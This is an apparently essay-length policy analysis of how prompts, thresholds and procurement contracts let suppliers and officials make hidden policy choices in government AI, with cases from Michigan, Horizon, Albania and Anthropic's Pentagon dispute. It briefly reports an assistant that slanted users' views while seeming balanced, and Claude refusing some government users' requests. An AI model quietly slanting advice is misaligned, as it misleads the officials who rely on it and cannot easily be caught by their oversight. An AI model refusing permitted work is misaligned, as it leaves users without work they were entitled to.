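It is hard to decide which outputs matter. The prompt behind a two-line summary of a minor bill may shape the summary of every bill that year, even though the summary itself looks low-stakes. Whoever sorts outputs into high and low stakes also sets another threshold. A track record includes only the faults that somebody noticed. The slanted assistant in the 2026 Cornell study would have earned an excellent track record from its users' ratings, because three-quarters of them found it balanced.

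Chile's rule carries a real consequence and doesn't depend on anyone guessing the stakes correctly. It also lets later readers see how a document was produced. But officials can evade it in the way Green describes for bans on "solely" automated decisions, by changing a few words to move a document out of the forbidden category. The colour shows how much of the work AI did, but not what instructions the AI was given. Explicit warnings of bias didn't protect the Cornell participants, so a coloured label is unlikely to do much better.

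Rey prefers a third approach, from the POPVOX Foundation, an American non-profit that works with legislatures and publishes the newsletter Rey writes for. It permanently reserves voting, signing and authenticating the official record for people, and bases how much AI may assist with other work on the stakes. It would not help a member who votes in person after reading a summary that left out the cost. Egge's rule and Chile's would probably allow that vote too.

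### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can catch a slanted setting only by comparing the output with something the setting didn't produce. The most obvious comparison is with the source document, using a link from each statement to the passage behind it. The Home Office's pilot summaries had no such links. Links help reviewers find false statements, but to find omissions they need the full instruction and preferably a second output written to a different but equally reasonable instruction. A reviewer who sees both summaries of the insulation bill side by side will quickly notice that one leaves out the rent increases. For a retrieval tool, reviewers need the list of documents in the collection and the passages that ranked just below the retrieval limit.

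To check a threshold, a reviewer has to see cases that the system did not flag, and the choice of cases matters. In the invented benefits office, the higher threshold left 9,350 claims unflagged, 40 of them fraudulent, so a random sample of 100 would most likely contain no fraud. The 1,010 claims between the two thresholds included 30 of those frauds. A sample of 100 from that range would contain about three frauds, along with 97 claims from honest people whom the lower threshold would have sent through an inquiry. That gives the reviewer a basis for judging whether the threshold is in the right place.

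Some slants don't show in any single case, however much the reviewer sees. Each mayor who takes six points from education after talking to a chatbot can give sensible reasons for it. Fisher and colleagues could tell that the chatbot was responsible only because other participants had used a neutral one. An office could create the same comparison by having staff prepare a random tenth of its briefings without the tool. Somebody with access to all the briefings would then check whether the two sets raise the same costs and objections and reach similar recommendations. This takes staff time, and the unaided briefings will have slants of their own. But if they mention the cost of a bill twice as often as the others do, the office would know to check first what the prompt says about costs.

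## How government contracts hand policy choices to suppliers

A reviewer can compare a summary with the prompt behind it only if the office has the prompt. If a supplier wrote the prompt, the contract determines whether officials may read it, who may change it and what a change costs. Governments buy much of their AI. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) cites a US senator's 2023 statement that commercial suppliers provided over half of the AI tools in federal agencies. Scholars estimate that the share is higher in states and cities, which have fewer in-house AI specialists.

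### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose the invented benefits office, with its 10,000 claims and 200 frauds, decides to buy a fraud detector. Its purchasing team writes a specification telling bidders what the office wants, and someone adds a requirement for at least 95% accuracy because that sounds demanding. Both thresholds the office compared earlier fall short of 95%, so using either would breach the contract, but a detector that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate and would pass. No supplier would deliver that, but a careful one would raise the threshold until accuracy reached 95%. The supplier would then have decided how many frauds to let through, without anyone in the office discussing it.

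When the bids arrived in one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, ten employees marked each one from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then invited the best three bidders to give a live demonstration. Marks like these help a city find a well-organised supplier, but they show little about how the product treats honest claimants. A demonstration may not show much either, since the supplier's sales staff run it. If a supplier kept its system behind a paywall, cities in the study had to sign a contract before they could use it.

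The way a supplier is paid can also influence where the threshold is set. Suppose the winning bidder charges £200 for each fraud its system finds. With the lower threshold, it finds 30 more frauds and earns an extra £6,000, but the office has to carry out 1,010 more inquiries at £45 each, costing it about £45,000. The supplier's engineers could prefer the lower threshold without either side acting in bad faith.

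After the office signs the contract, the supplier's engineers install the product and send the project manager a list of questions. The manager answers the ones that look like policy, such as which benefits to cover, and skips the ones that look technical. A skipped question might be how to score a claim with a missing document. The engineers could treat the missing document as neutral, which protects people who have lost their papers, or as suspicious, which catches some people who never had any. If the manager doesn't answer, the engineers will probably use whatever the last customer chose, and that customer may have been a tax office with quite different clients.

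After delivery, any change the office wants requires a change request, a formal order for extra work that the supplier prices separately. If moving the threshold costs £15,000 and takes three months, a manager who thinks it is slightly wrong will probably leave it alone. The supplier's own updates are free, but may change people's scores just as much. Some contracts also limit support. One city in the study was struggling to reach its supplier and discovered that it had agreed to a maximum of five support calls.

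By the time the contract comes up for renewal, the official who wrote the specification may have left, and only the supplier knows what the settings are and why. A rival would have to start again, and the office could not tell whether the rival's system treated claimants differently, because it never had a record of how the old one treated them. The seven cities often did not renegotiate their contracts, and after harms came to light, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. An April 2025 memorandum from the US budget office tells federal agencies to guard against this kind of dependence when they buy AI, and to have suppliers give notice before adding new AI features.

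### Gender in a sentencing score

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) attributes much of this to the law treating software as an ordinary purchase, like furniture. American procurement rules promote low prices, innovation and fair competition between bidders, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge a contract. If an agency put the same policy choices into a regulation, it would have to give reasons, invite public comment and be ready to defend the result in court against a claim that it was arbitrary.

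Their opening example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, which Wisconsin judges consulted in the *Loomis* case. Eric Loomis objected to his sentence partly because the software took gender into account, which Wisconsin judges may not do in sentencing. The state replied that men and women took the same assessment and the software then compared each offender with a "norming" group of his or her own gender. The supplier's guide for practitioners listed separate male and female comparison groups but did not mention norming. In 2017 the US Supreme Court asked the federal government whether it should hear the case. The government's lawyer conceded that the use of gender raised a serious constitutional question, but advised against taking this case because it was "unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender", and the court declined to hear it.

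The choice of comparison group can change a defendant's risk category. COMPAS ranks each raw score against a reference group on a scale of one to ten and labels the top three steps high risk. Suppose a woman's raw score is higher than 85% of women's scores but only 55% of men's. Ranked among women, she scores nine, which is high risk. Ranked among men, she scores six, which is medium. The right comparison depends on whether the judge wants to know how dangerous she is compared with other women or how likely she is to reoffend. These questions differ because women reoffend less often on average.

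Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that Wisconsin had considered how the software should treat gender when buying it, and concluded that the state had left the choice to the supplier. They inferred this from a gap in the records, which is weaker evidence than a document showing the supplier making the choice. An open debate might also have led to the same result, since Wisconsin's highest court accepted the use of gender on the grounds that it made the scores more accurate. But judges had used the software in thousands of cases, and no court could establish during the litigation how it used gender.

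Wisconsin was not unusual. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who used public records requests to ask 42 agencies in 23 states about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County could supply both its algorithm, including the weight of every factor, and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most agencies did not have access to the model or its design. Most also had no record of the problem the model was supposed to solve or of how they would judge its success. Without such a record, an agency can hardly notice that its supplier has solved a different problem.

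Mulligan and Bamberger conclude from such evidence that governments "play no role in setting important policy" when they buy these systems. This is not always true. Allegheny County also used an outside team, but it still chose its cut-offs and published its reasons. Its example shows that a government can keep control of a system it buys, provided that it asks for the details and employs people who can understand them.

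Mulligan and Bamberger propose treating important design choices as policy. They would have agencies call on a central team of government technologists, publish impact assessments, and insist on "contestable design", in which the software exposes its value-laden settings so that people can argue about and change them. They would limit the full procedure to choices that restrict an agency's later discretion or decide between competing values, which would avoid the delay of holding a public consultation on every software licence. Someone would still have to recognise such a choice when it appears in a supplier's questionnaire, and many of the officials Nouws interviewed in the Netherlands would not have.

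### Purchases that skip the tender

Rules for tenders help only when a government holds a tender. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024, most of them in technology departments. Five of the seven cities could not build AI systems themselves. For large purchases, staff followed a standard six-step process that included a public call for bids and a negotiated contract, but they often took a shorter route when buying AI.

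The most common shortcut was to buy tools with a government payment card. Cities let employees use the cards for anything below a certain price, assuming that cheap purchases carried little risk. An official in one city said there was little oversight of these purchases, and little ability even to see them, until a department had made them. A chatbot subscription costs about as much as an office chair but carries more risk, because an employee can use it to draft decisions about residents or paste confidential files into it. One employee had used a free transcription tool whose maker could have kept residents' information and trained its models on it.

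Gifts can escape scrutiny in the same way, as when Palantir, an American data company, donated its predictive policing software to New Orleans. So can "piggyback" contracts, in which a city adopts an agreement that a supplier has already made with a different government. This saves months of work, but the city also accepts terms and settings negotiated for another government's residents, and it often adds none of its own.

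Even a formal review could miss the important questions. City IT departments normally ask whether software is secure, easy to use and compatible with their existing systems, and assume that it does what it should. In several of the anecdotes, suppliers did not volunteer basic facts about their products. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the supplier the risk that it would give residents false information. A purchasing specialist said, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI."

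Three of the cities had begun to fix this. They added questions to their tenders, often from a fact sheet that a coalition of local governments had written. The fact sheet covers what data trained the system and how the supplier tested it. The three cities also set up a separate AI review that employees could request for any tool, including free ones. One city ran its review through the software it already used for all purchases, so staff were fairly confident of catching every AI system. Few of the other cities had such a central system.

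Johnson and colleagues recruited a small sample through personal contacts, which favoured larger cities, and did not interview suppliers. Employees of the smaller cities felt the least prepared, so small towns probably do worse than the cities in the study.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, with a full contract and a budget of about $47 million. FAST Enterprises supplied the core software, the SAS Institute had a contract for fraud detection, and CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project. MiDAS was a rule-based program that did not learn from data, but it decided who had committed fraud.

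The program compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports. Employers reported wages by the quarter, so in some cases the system spread a quarter's pay evenly across the weeks and made honest claimants look as if they had hidden earnings, as Robodebt later did. The system then posted a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked. People who did not answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. Michigan imposed a penalty of four times the overpayment, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000 before interest. The agency collected these debts from wages and tax refunds.

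The legislature had reserved the penalty for people who lied intentionally. The agency and its suppliers worked together on the design of the system, which inferred intent from a mismatch or from silence. Nobody had asked legislators whether failing to open a message should count as proof of lying. Claimants who sued in federal court blamed both the agency and its suppliers.

The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings in the summer of 2015, after the first federal lawsuit. It then reviewed its own cases:

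| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the system alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Made with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to roughly 44,000 false findings. The second row also gives reason to doubt human checks, since officials took part in more than 20,000 findings and nearly half of those were wrong. The gap between the two groups does not measure how much the staff helped, because the groups may have contained different kinds of case.

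Some of the people affected filed for bankruptcy or lost their homes while they contested the debts. The state refunded about $21 million. In July 2022 Michigan's supreme court confirmed that claimants could sue the state for damages under its constitution, and that autumn the state agreed to pay about 3,000 of them another $20 million. The companies that had built the system paid none of that $20 million.

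### The Post Office and Fujitsu

In the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, the supplier could change customers' records directly. Horizon is an accounting and till system with no AI in it, built by ICL, a subsidiary of Fujitsu. The state-owned Post Office began installing it in its branches in 1999. Independent sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, and when Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office treated it as money the sub-postmaster owed.

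Two decisions by the Post Office made the software's errors much more harmful. In 2005 it stopped letting sub-postmasters move a disputed shortfall into a holding account while somebody looked into it. After that, a branch had to accept the figure on the screen before it could start its next accounting period. The contract with Fujitsu also included only a fixed number of requests for detailed audit data each year, with a charge for any more. The Post Office therefore had a financial reason not to ask for data that could have cleared an accused sub-postmaster.

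Fujitsu's support staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts from their own offices, and in the original version of Horizon they could make these entries look as if they came from the branch. In 2011 the Post Office's auditors, Ernst & Young, warned of weak controls over Fujitsu employees' privileged access. Separation of duties is meant to prevent this problem by stopping any one person from both making and approving a sensitive change. In 2014 a review by the consultancy Deloitte described ways of altering branch data. Yet in 2015, when a former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, told the BBC that he and his colleagues had changed accounts remotely, the Post Office denied that this was possible.

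The denial of remote access mattered because prosecutions relied on it. If nobody else could alter the accounts, the sub-postmaster appeared responsible for any shortfall. More than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015, many in cases that the Post Office brought itself. In December 2019 the High Court found that remote access had existed all along and that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024.

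Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, leads the public inquiry. The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, concluded that senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained that its data was always accurate. It also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. Williams left the question of which individuals and companies were to blame to a later part of the report.

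Sub-postmasters paid first, often with savings or borrowed money. A group of 555 settled with the Post Office for about £58 million in 2019, but legal costs took most of it. Taxpayers have since funded several compensation schemes, whose total cost had passed £1 billion by mid-2025. Fujitsu's European head told members of parliament in January 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute, but it had not yet paid anything towards the schemes when the inquiry's first volume appeared.

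The division of responsibility made the denial easier, because the Post Office's lawyers ran the prosecutions, in many cases without knowing what Fujitsu's engineers could do. If the contract had required Fujitsu to give the Post Office a log of every remote change, and the Post Office to show that log to any accused sub-postmaster, the lawyers would have known about the changes.

### The agency behind Albania's AI minister

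Suppliers can also try to control the purchase itself. In January 2025 AKSHI, the Albanian government's digital agency, launched a chatbot named Diella. Later that year the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella to parliament as a government minister who would eventually help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders. In December 2025 the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and its deputy director went under house arrest in a case brought by Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that prosecutors suspect both of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders. The claims against the accused that follow are allegations that no court has tested at trial.

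According to the prosecutors, officials used the specification to choose the winner by demanding a security clearance that few companies had, for contracts that involved no classified information. Tirana Times' *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings, BIRN* (2025), a reprint from the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, gives the example of a tender for the civil aviation authority. It also reports that officials set the maximum price by averaging estimates from several companies, which then bid for the work. One company at the centre of the case made a profit of almost €11 million on revenue of nearly €18 million in 2024, which taxpayers paid for if the allegations are true.

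In August 2025, men posing as investigators allegedly kidnapped a businessman who had repeatedly appealed against AKSHI's tender criteria, and threatened him until he agreed to withdraw. Prosecutors also accuse senior officials of taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

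The case is still under investigation. In mid-August 2026 prosecutors had charged the director and the deputy but had not yet indicted anybody. They describe two businessmen as the group's leaders. One was under arrest in France, and Albania had requested his extradition, according to SkyWeb's *Mega skandali AKSHI, Shqipëria kërkon zyrtarisht ekstradimin e Ermal Beqirit* (2026). Police had arrested the other by the end of that month, as Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports. Karçanaj, by then the former director, was no longer under house arrest but had to report to the prosecutors when Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* covered her appearance there on 12 October. On 10 November Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026) reported that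 the inquiry was still open and had widened to include a former head of the state intelligence service.

A week later the government presented a new model of centralised purchasing, which the public broadcaster reported under a headline about "Minister Diella" (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). According to Rama's speech (Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*), Diella is to oversee how technical specifications are drafted, maximum prices calculated and bids evaluated, and to draw on more than 40 public registers so that companies need not collect documents. Officials are to keep the final decisions. Rama also defended the existing system, in which the share of procedures without competition had fallen from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% the previous year. The economy minister wants AI in public purchasing by the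 autumn of the following year.

Prosecutors say officials and companies rigged tenders through the specifications, the maximum prices and the evaluation of bids. Software could help at each of these stages, for instance by flagging a tender that requires a security clearance but involves no classified data. But someone has to write that rule, and that person could also leave it out or exempt certain buyers. A dishonest setting would affect every tender, so a dishonest official would no longer have to interfere with them one by one. The government says Diella's decisions will be open to audit. An audit would be most useful if it covered the settings and the people who can change them, as well as individual tenders.

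### What American suppliers must disclose

The most detailed national rules on the contents of a purchased language model came from a political dispute. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, covers accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. New contracts must include these principles, and a supplier that breaks them and doesn't fix the problem must pay to remove its system.

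This provides some of the transparency that Mulligan and Bamberger wanted, but the order lets a supplier show its neutrality by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications, its evaluations or other relevant documents. A supplier can therefore keep the prompt private and hand over test results instead. The order also asks agencies to avoid demanding model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) where practicable, and it allows exceptions for national security systems.

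The budget office set out the details in a memorandum in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. For every language model, an agency must obtain at least the acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its limitations, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. It can also ask how the developer trained the model, how the model scored on tests for bias, what system-level instructions it runs under, including system prompts, and what a reseller or integrator has changed. The last item matters because the company that made the model often did not write the prompt that the agency's staff will work under.

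These rules would not catch the two summaries of the insulation bill. Neither prompt contains a partisan judgement and both produce accurate sentences, so they would probably pass a test for political bias. The rules also do not require anyone to decide in public which facts a summary should include. They work better against a supplier that deliberately favours one party, and their disclosure terms give an agency a legal basis for reading a prompt it has paid for, although the agency has to ask for it.

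In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs central purchasing for federal agencies, published a draft clause that would give the government the right to use a purchased AI system for any lawful purpose. The clause would also bar the system from refusing work because of the supplier's own policies. Suppliers could not then build their values into a product as refusals, and the agency would have both the discretion and the duty to decide what the system should not do.

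### Whether a supplier can change a delivered model

The draft appeared during a dispute over this point between the US defence department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Under a July 2025 contract, Claude became the first leading commercial model approved for classified government networks, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The department wanted looser terms, Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company before. Anthropic sued in two courts.

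Government lawyers argued in a March filing that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour before or during a military operation if it thought the department was crossing the company's red lines. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told the appeals court that once it has deployed its technology in classified settings, it has no visibility into it, no technical ability to intervene and no "kill switch". It added that the Pentagon can test each model before deployment.

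The courts reached different outcomes. In the California case, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's record for its actions "slim", and Anthropic won. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority relied partly on restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

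Both sides' technical claims can be true, because a supplier that cannot reach a model on a closed network may still have shaped how it behaves there by training it before delivery. Sub-postmasters using Horizon had to worry that Fujitsu's staff might alter their accounts at any time. A department with a sealed copy of a model has to worry instead about what the supplier built into it and what will change in the next version. Testing before deployment helps with both of these, but only for the tasks that the testers think of.

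The restrictions in Claude were at least easy to notice, because the department had signed a contract that banned certain uses, and users can tell when the model refuses a request. A model that quietly gave less weight to one kind of evidence would be much harder to detect, and it could behave that way without either party being at fault. The appeals court's majority held that balancing such risks in wartime is a job for the president and the secretary. That is a reasonable answer to who should decide, but it does not help an agency find out what choices its supplier has already made.

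A buyer can get some of that information without winning an argument about authority. It can insist on a fixed version of the model, so that nothing changes without its consent, and run a few hundred of its own past cases through every proposed replacement. If the old and new versions give different answers, the agency will know that the supplier has changed something. The Post Office's lawyers did not have that information about Horizon. But a fixed version ages, and Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors replace their models every few months. An agency that declines every update ends up with a weaker tool, while one that accepts them all has to run the comparison several times a year and needs staff with time to read the results.

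## Who answers for a configuration choice under existing law

Suppose an agency compares the old and new versions of its system and finds that an update has pushed several hundred honest claimants above the cut-off. An engineer, a contractor, the head of the agency and a minister all had some part in that. Each answers to somebody, but it is less clear that any of them is responsible for the cut-off.

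Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability strictly, as a relationship in which an actor has to explain their conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament, that can question and judge it. The actor must also face possible consequences, though these can be informal, such as a ruined reputation. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular body has to examine it. Consulting the public beforehand is not enough either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

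This is how the four people in the example fare:

| | Who can question them | What can happen to them | What they usually know about the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on the payroll | A line manager | A reprimand or dismissal | Its value, and how they arrived at it |
| Contractor | The agency's contract manager | Contract penalties, no renewal | Its value, and often the values other customers use |
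| Agency head | Ministers, auditors, courts, parliamentary committees | Public criticism, removal, a court order | That the system exists, and how many cases it flags |
| Minister | Parliament, the press, voters | Resignation, loss of office | Whatever officials put in a briefing |

Agency heads and ministers answer to the public but rarely know how an AI system is configured. The engineers and contractors who do know answer only to a manager. Bovens explains that in a parliamentary system, power passes from voters to members of parliament, then to ministers and officials, and each owes an explanation to whoever gave them that power. This accountability breaks down when someone doesn't know what to ask the person below them. The member of parliament who asked about faulty asylum summaries could hardly have asked a follow-up question about the prompt, which the Home Office will not release.

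The clerks of the Commons Table Office came closer to passing the test. They told a committee of members how many questions they card (hold back to query with the member), answered follow-ups and offered to apply different rules. But the members they serve also oversee them, which is unusual.

A contractor has to explain only what the contract covers. An engineer is even less likely to face consequences from outsiders. Bovens counts professional bodies as accountability forums, and a doctor who makes a serious mistake may have to justify it to a disciplinary tribunal, but most software engineers hold no licence that a tribunal could take away. Sahil Lavingia, who wrote the "munchable" prompt, lost his post after talking to the press, but he is not known to have faced any consequence for the prompt itself.

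Even a determined forum may fail to find the person responsible. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. People join a project, copy what they find, add something of their own and leave before the results are known. He calls the outcome "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". An example would be a threshold that a supplier's engineer carried over from the previous customer.

### When a setting is a rule

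One way around this problem is to treat the setting itself as something the public has a right to see and dispute. The American legal scholar Danielle Citron made the case for this in *Technological Due Process* (2008). When an American agency decides one person's case, it has to give that person notice and a chance to be heard. When it makes a general rule, it usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them, a procedure known as notice and comment. Citron argued that software makes rules and decides cases in one step, and that agencies then follow neither procedure properly.

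Citron starts from the federal Administrative Procedure Act, which defines a rule, roughly, as an agency statement that will apply in future and that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. Code that will decide thousands of claims fits this definition. She thought it did not matter that the programmer never meant to make policy, because courts look at what an agency does. One federal appeals court found that a supposedly non-binding policy statement was a rule after the agency had followed it in about 292 of 300 cases.

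Her main evidence was Colorado's benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, its programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the code. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income limits that were not in any law. A newspaper reported the problem in 2005, and the state fixed it nearly two years later. State auditors found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food-stamp applications. Throughout this period, officials reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions.

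The argument has weak points. Agencies may clarify an existing rule without consulting anyone, and Citron conceded that some altered code might count as clarification. When she wrote, some courts required consultation if an agency changed a settled interpretation, but the Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2015, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*. The Act also exempts matters relating to grants, benefits and contracts. Congress and federal agencies have overridden the exemption for Medicaid and food stamps, but it would still have covered DOGE's prompt for cancelling contracts. A setting that staff often depart from is also harder to call a rule. Supervisors in Allegheny County overrode about a quarter of the high-risk defaults, while the agency in the 292 cases followed its statement far more closely.

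Requiring an office to publish a draft and wait for comments each time somebody reworded a prompt would also be impractical, because the office would soon stop correcting its prompts. Citron's answer was to rely heavily on testing. Independent policy experts would write a large set of invented cases with the correct outcomes, and the agency would run them before launch and after every change in policy. The agency would not accept a supplier's system that failed, and it might keep the cases secret so that nobody could build the software to pass them.

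Such a test would have caught Colorado's rule about cancer patients, because federal law specified the correct outcome. It can't check a threshold in the same way, because no list of correct outcomes will show whether an office should investigate 33 honest people to catch one more fraud. Consultation is worth the delay for such choices, but much less so for a mistranslated statute.

### What three courts decided

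Three American lawsuits have tested these ideas, and in each of them people had lost something after a formula was introduced or applied.

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid should get, guided by a computerised assessment. The state's Department of Human Services then switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups with set allowances. One woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state supreme court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from using the new method on the people who had sued. The court held that they were likely to win because the department's public notice had not made clear that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement, an argument very close to Citron's theory.

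The court did not decide how many hours anyone needed or whether the algorithm was any good. The litigation revealed that the software supplier had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, but the ruling did not depend on that. Arkansas could still adopt an algorithm after proper consultation, and by 2019 it was using a different one.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho did examine the quality of the tool. The state used a formula to set yearly care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities, and many people's budgets fell without a usable explanation. Officials at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. Its makers had started with several years of past records and discarded about two-thirds of them as faulty or incomplete. The court held that the formula was too unreliable to use as it stood, and that budgets based on it were arbitrary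 and violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes something away. The court also found fault with the notices and the appeals, and told the state to repair the tool and test it regularly. It did not forbid the state to set budgets by formula, and it did not set any budgets itself.

Houston's school district rated teachers partly by a score from the SAS Institute, which also worked on Michigan's unemployment-fraud system, and could dismiss those who scored badly. The score estimated how much a teacher had added to pupils' test results, but teachers could not check it because SAS kept its formulas and code secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court held that this might violate due process and let the claim go to trial. It rejected the argument that the scores were too irrational for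 the district to use at all. It also did not require SAS to reveal its secrets, reasoning that a district that cannot explain a secret score should drop the policy that depends on it. The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

Other courts may find the Houston ruling persuasive but are not bound by it, and it came from a trial court at an early stage of the case. Still, an agency that loses on this ground has a strong reason to demand the formula from its next supplier.

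None of the three courts held an engineer or a supplier responsible for a setting. Richard Armstrong, the named defendant in the Idaho case, was the head of the department. The claimants also knew that they had lost hours, budgets or jobs. An asylum applicant who never learns that a summary exists would struggle to bring such a lawsuit, and most people affected by AI advisory systems are in a similar position.

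### Whether a register would show the change

Registers are supposed to help people who don't know that a system was involved. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. Government departments describe what the tool does, who supplied it, what data it uses and how people check its output. The template does not require the text of a prompt or the value of a threshold. Departments should keep their entries up to date, but they decide which changes matter. The duty comes from government policy, not statute, and as of June 2026 the Home Office had left its asylum tools out of the register.

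American federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses under a 2020 executive order, and Congress has since put the duty into law. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish theirs. Each entry covers a use of AI rather than its settings, so lowering a threshold would not change the public entry. For "high-impact" AI, which is the main basis for decisions on matters such as benefits, the budget office's April 2025 memorandum also requires testing, monitoring and an impact assessment. The internal records of this work might show the new threshold if staff had kept them current. A yearly inventory would also probably have recorded Lavingia's script only after the contracts had ended, because the script was ready within two days.

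The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for a list of high-risk uses, including decisions on public benefits, asylum claims and some police risk assessments. Before using such a system, a public body must assess its impact on fundamental rights, including who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. The body must send the results to a regulator and register its use of the system in an EU database. Entries for policing, migration and asylum go into a non-public section.

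These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone the rules for listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027. The Act as passed in 2024 gave systems already in use at public authorities until August 2030.

A public body that lowered its threshold would probably have to revise its assessment, because the change would affect more people, and perhaps different people. But the body decides for itself whether the old assessment is out of date, and the database holds only a summary. A bigger change can count as a "substantial modification" if the supplier did not plan for it and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. A public body that makes such a change takes on the supplier's legal duties. Rotterdam's changes to its welfare model might have counted. Rewording a summariser's prompt probably would not.

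Some AI advisory systems may not fall under the high-risk rules. The Act exempts a system that only performs a preparatory task for a decision, unless it profiles people. The maker of an interview summariser could argue that summarising is preparation. Critics could reply that a summary strongly influences the decision if the official reads it instead of the transcript. Regulators and courts have yet to settle the question.

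So a benefits office could lower its cut-off from 70 to 60 under any of these schemes without the public finding out from the register. Most of the schemes do not apply to parliaments. Bovens regards openness as a precondition for accountability because the forum that holds someone to account needs information. A journalist or an auditor can at least learn from a register which office to ask, but they would have to know that the cut-off had changed to ask about the change.

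### Passing liability along the chain

Britain has no general AI law, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has concluded that existing laws put responsibility on the wrong organisations. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the committee found that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have less power and money, and are badly placed to spot a risk or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever can best prevent the harm.

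The committee's press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), explains that British laws which could cover AI apply mainly once a system is deployed, and that regulators cannot test or block a system before its release. The committee wants an AI bill to put duties on everyone responsible for designing, amending or using a system, graded by their role and the seriousness of the risk. "Amending" could cover a contractor who writes a prompt for someone else's model. The committee also rejected the idea that simply having a human in the loop counts as meaningful human involvement. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, it suggested the EU's AI Act as a possible starting point for the duties, and wanted high-risk systems to need approval before anyone supplies or uses them.

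Two months earlier, a group of legal experts, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, had concluded more reassuringly that existing principles of English private law can generally deal with harm caused by AI, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). Contracts will remain the main way of dividing the risk, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. The taskforce gave the example of a hospital trust that buys a faulty diagnostic tool. The trust cannot escape a patient's claim by blaming the developer, but it can seek a contribution from the developer afterwards, as the law firm Mills & Reeve explains. The taskforce's statement isn't law, though English judges have adopted its earlier ones. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* adds that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not have foreseen.

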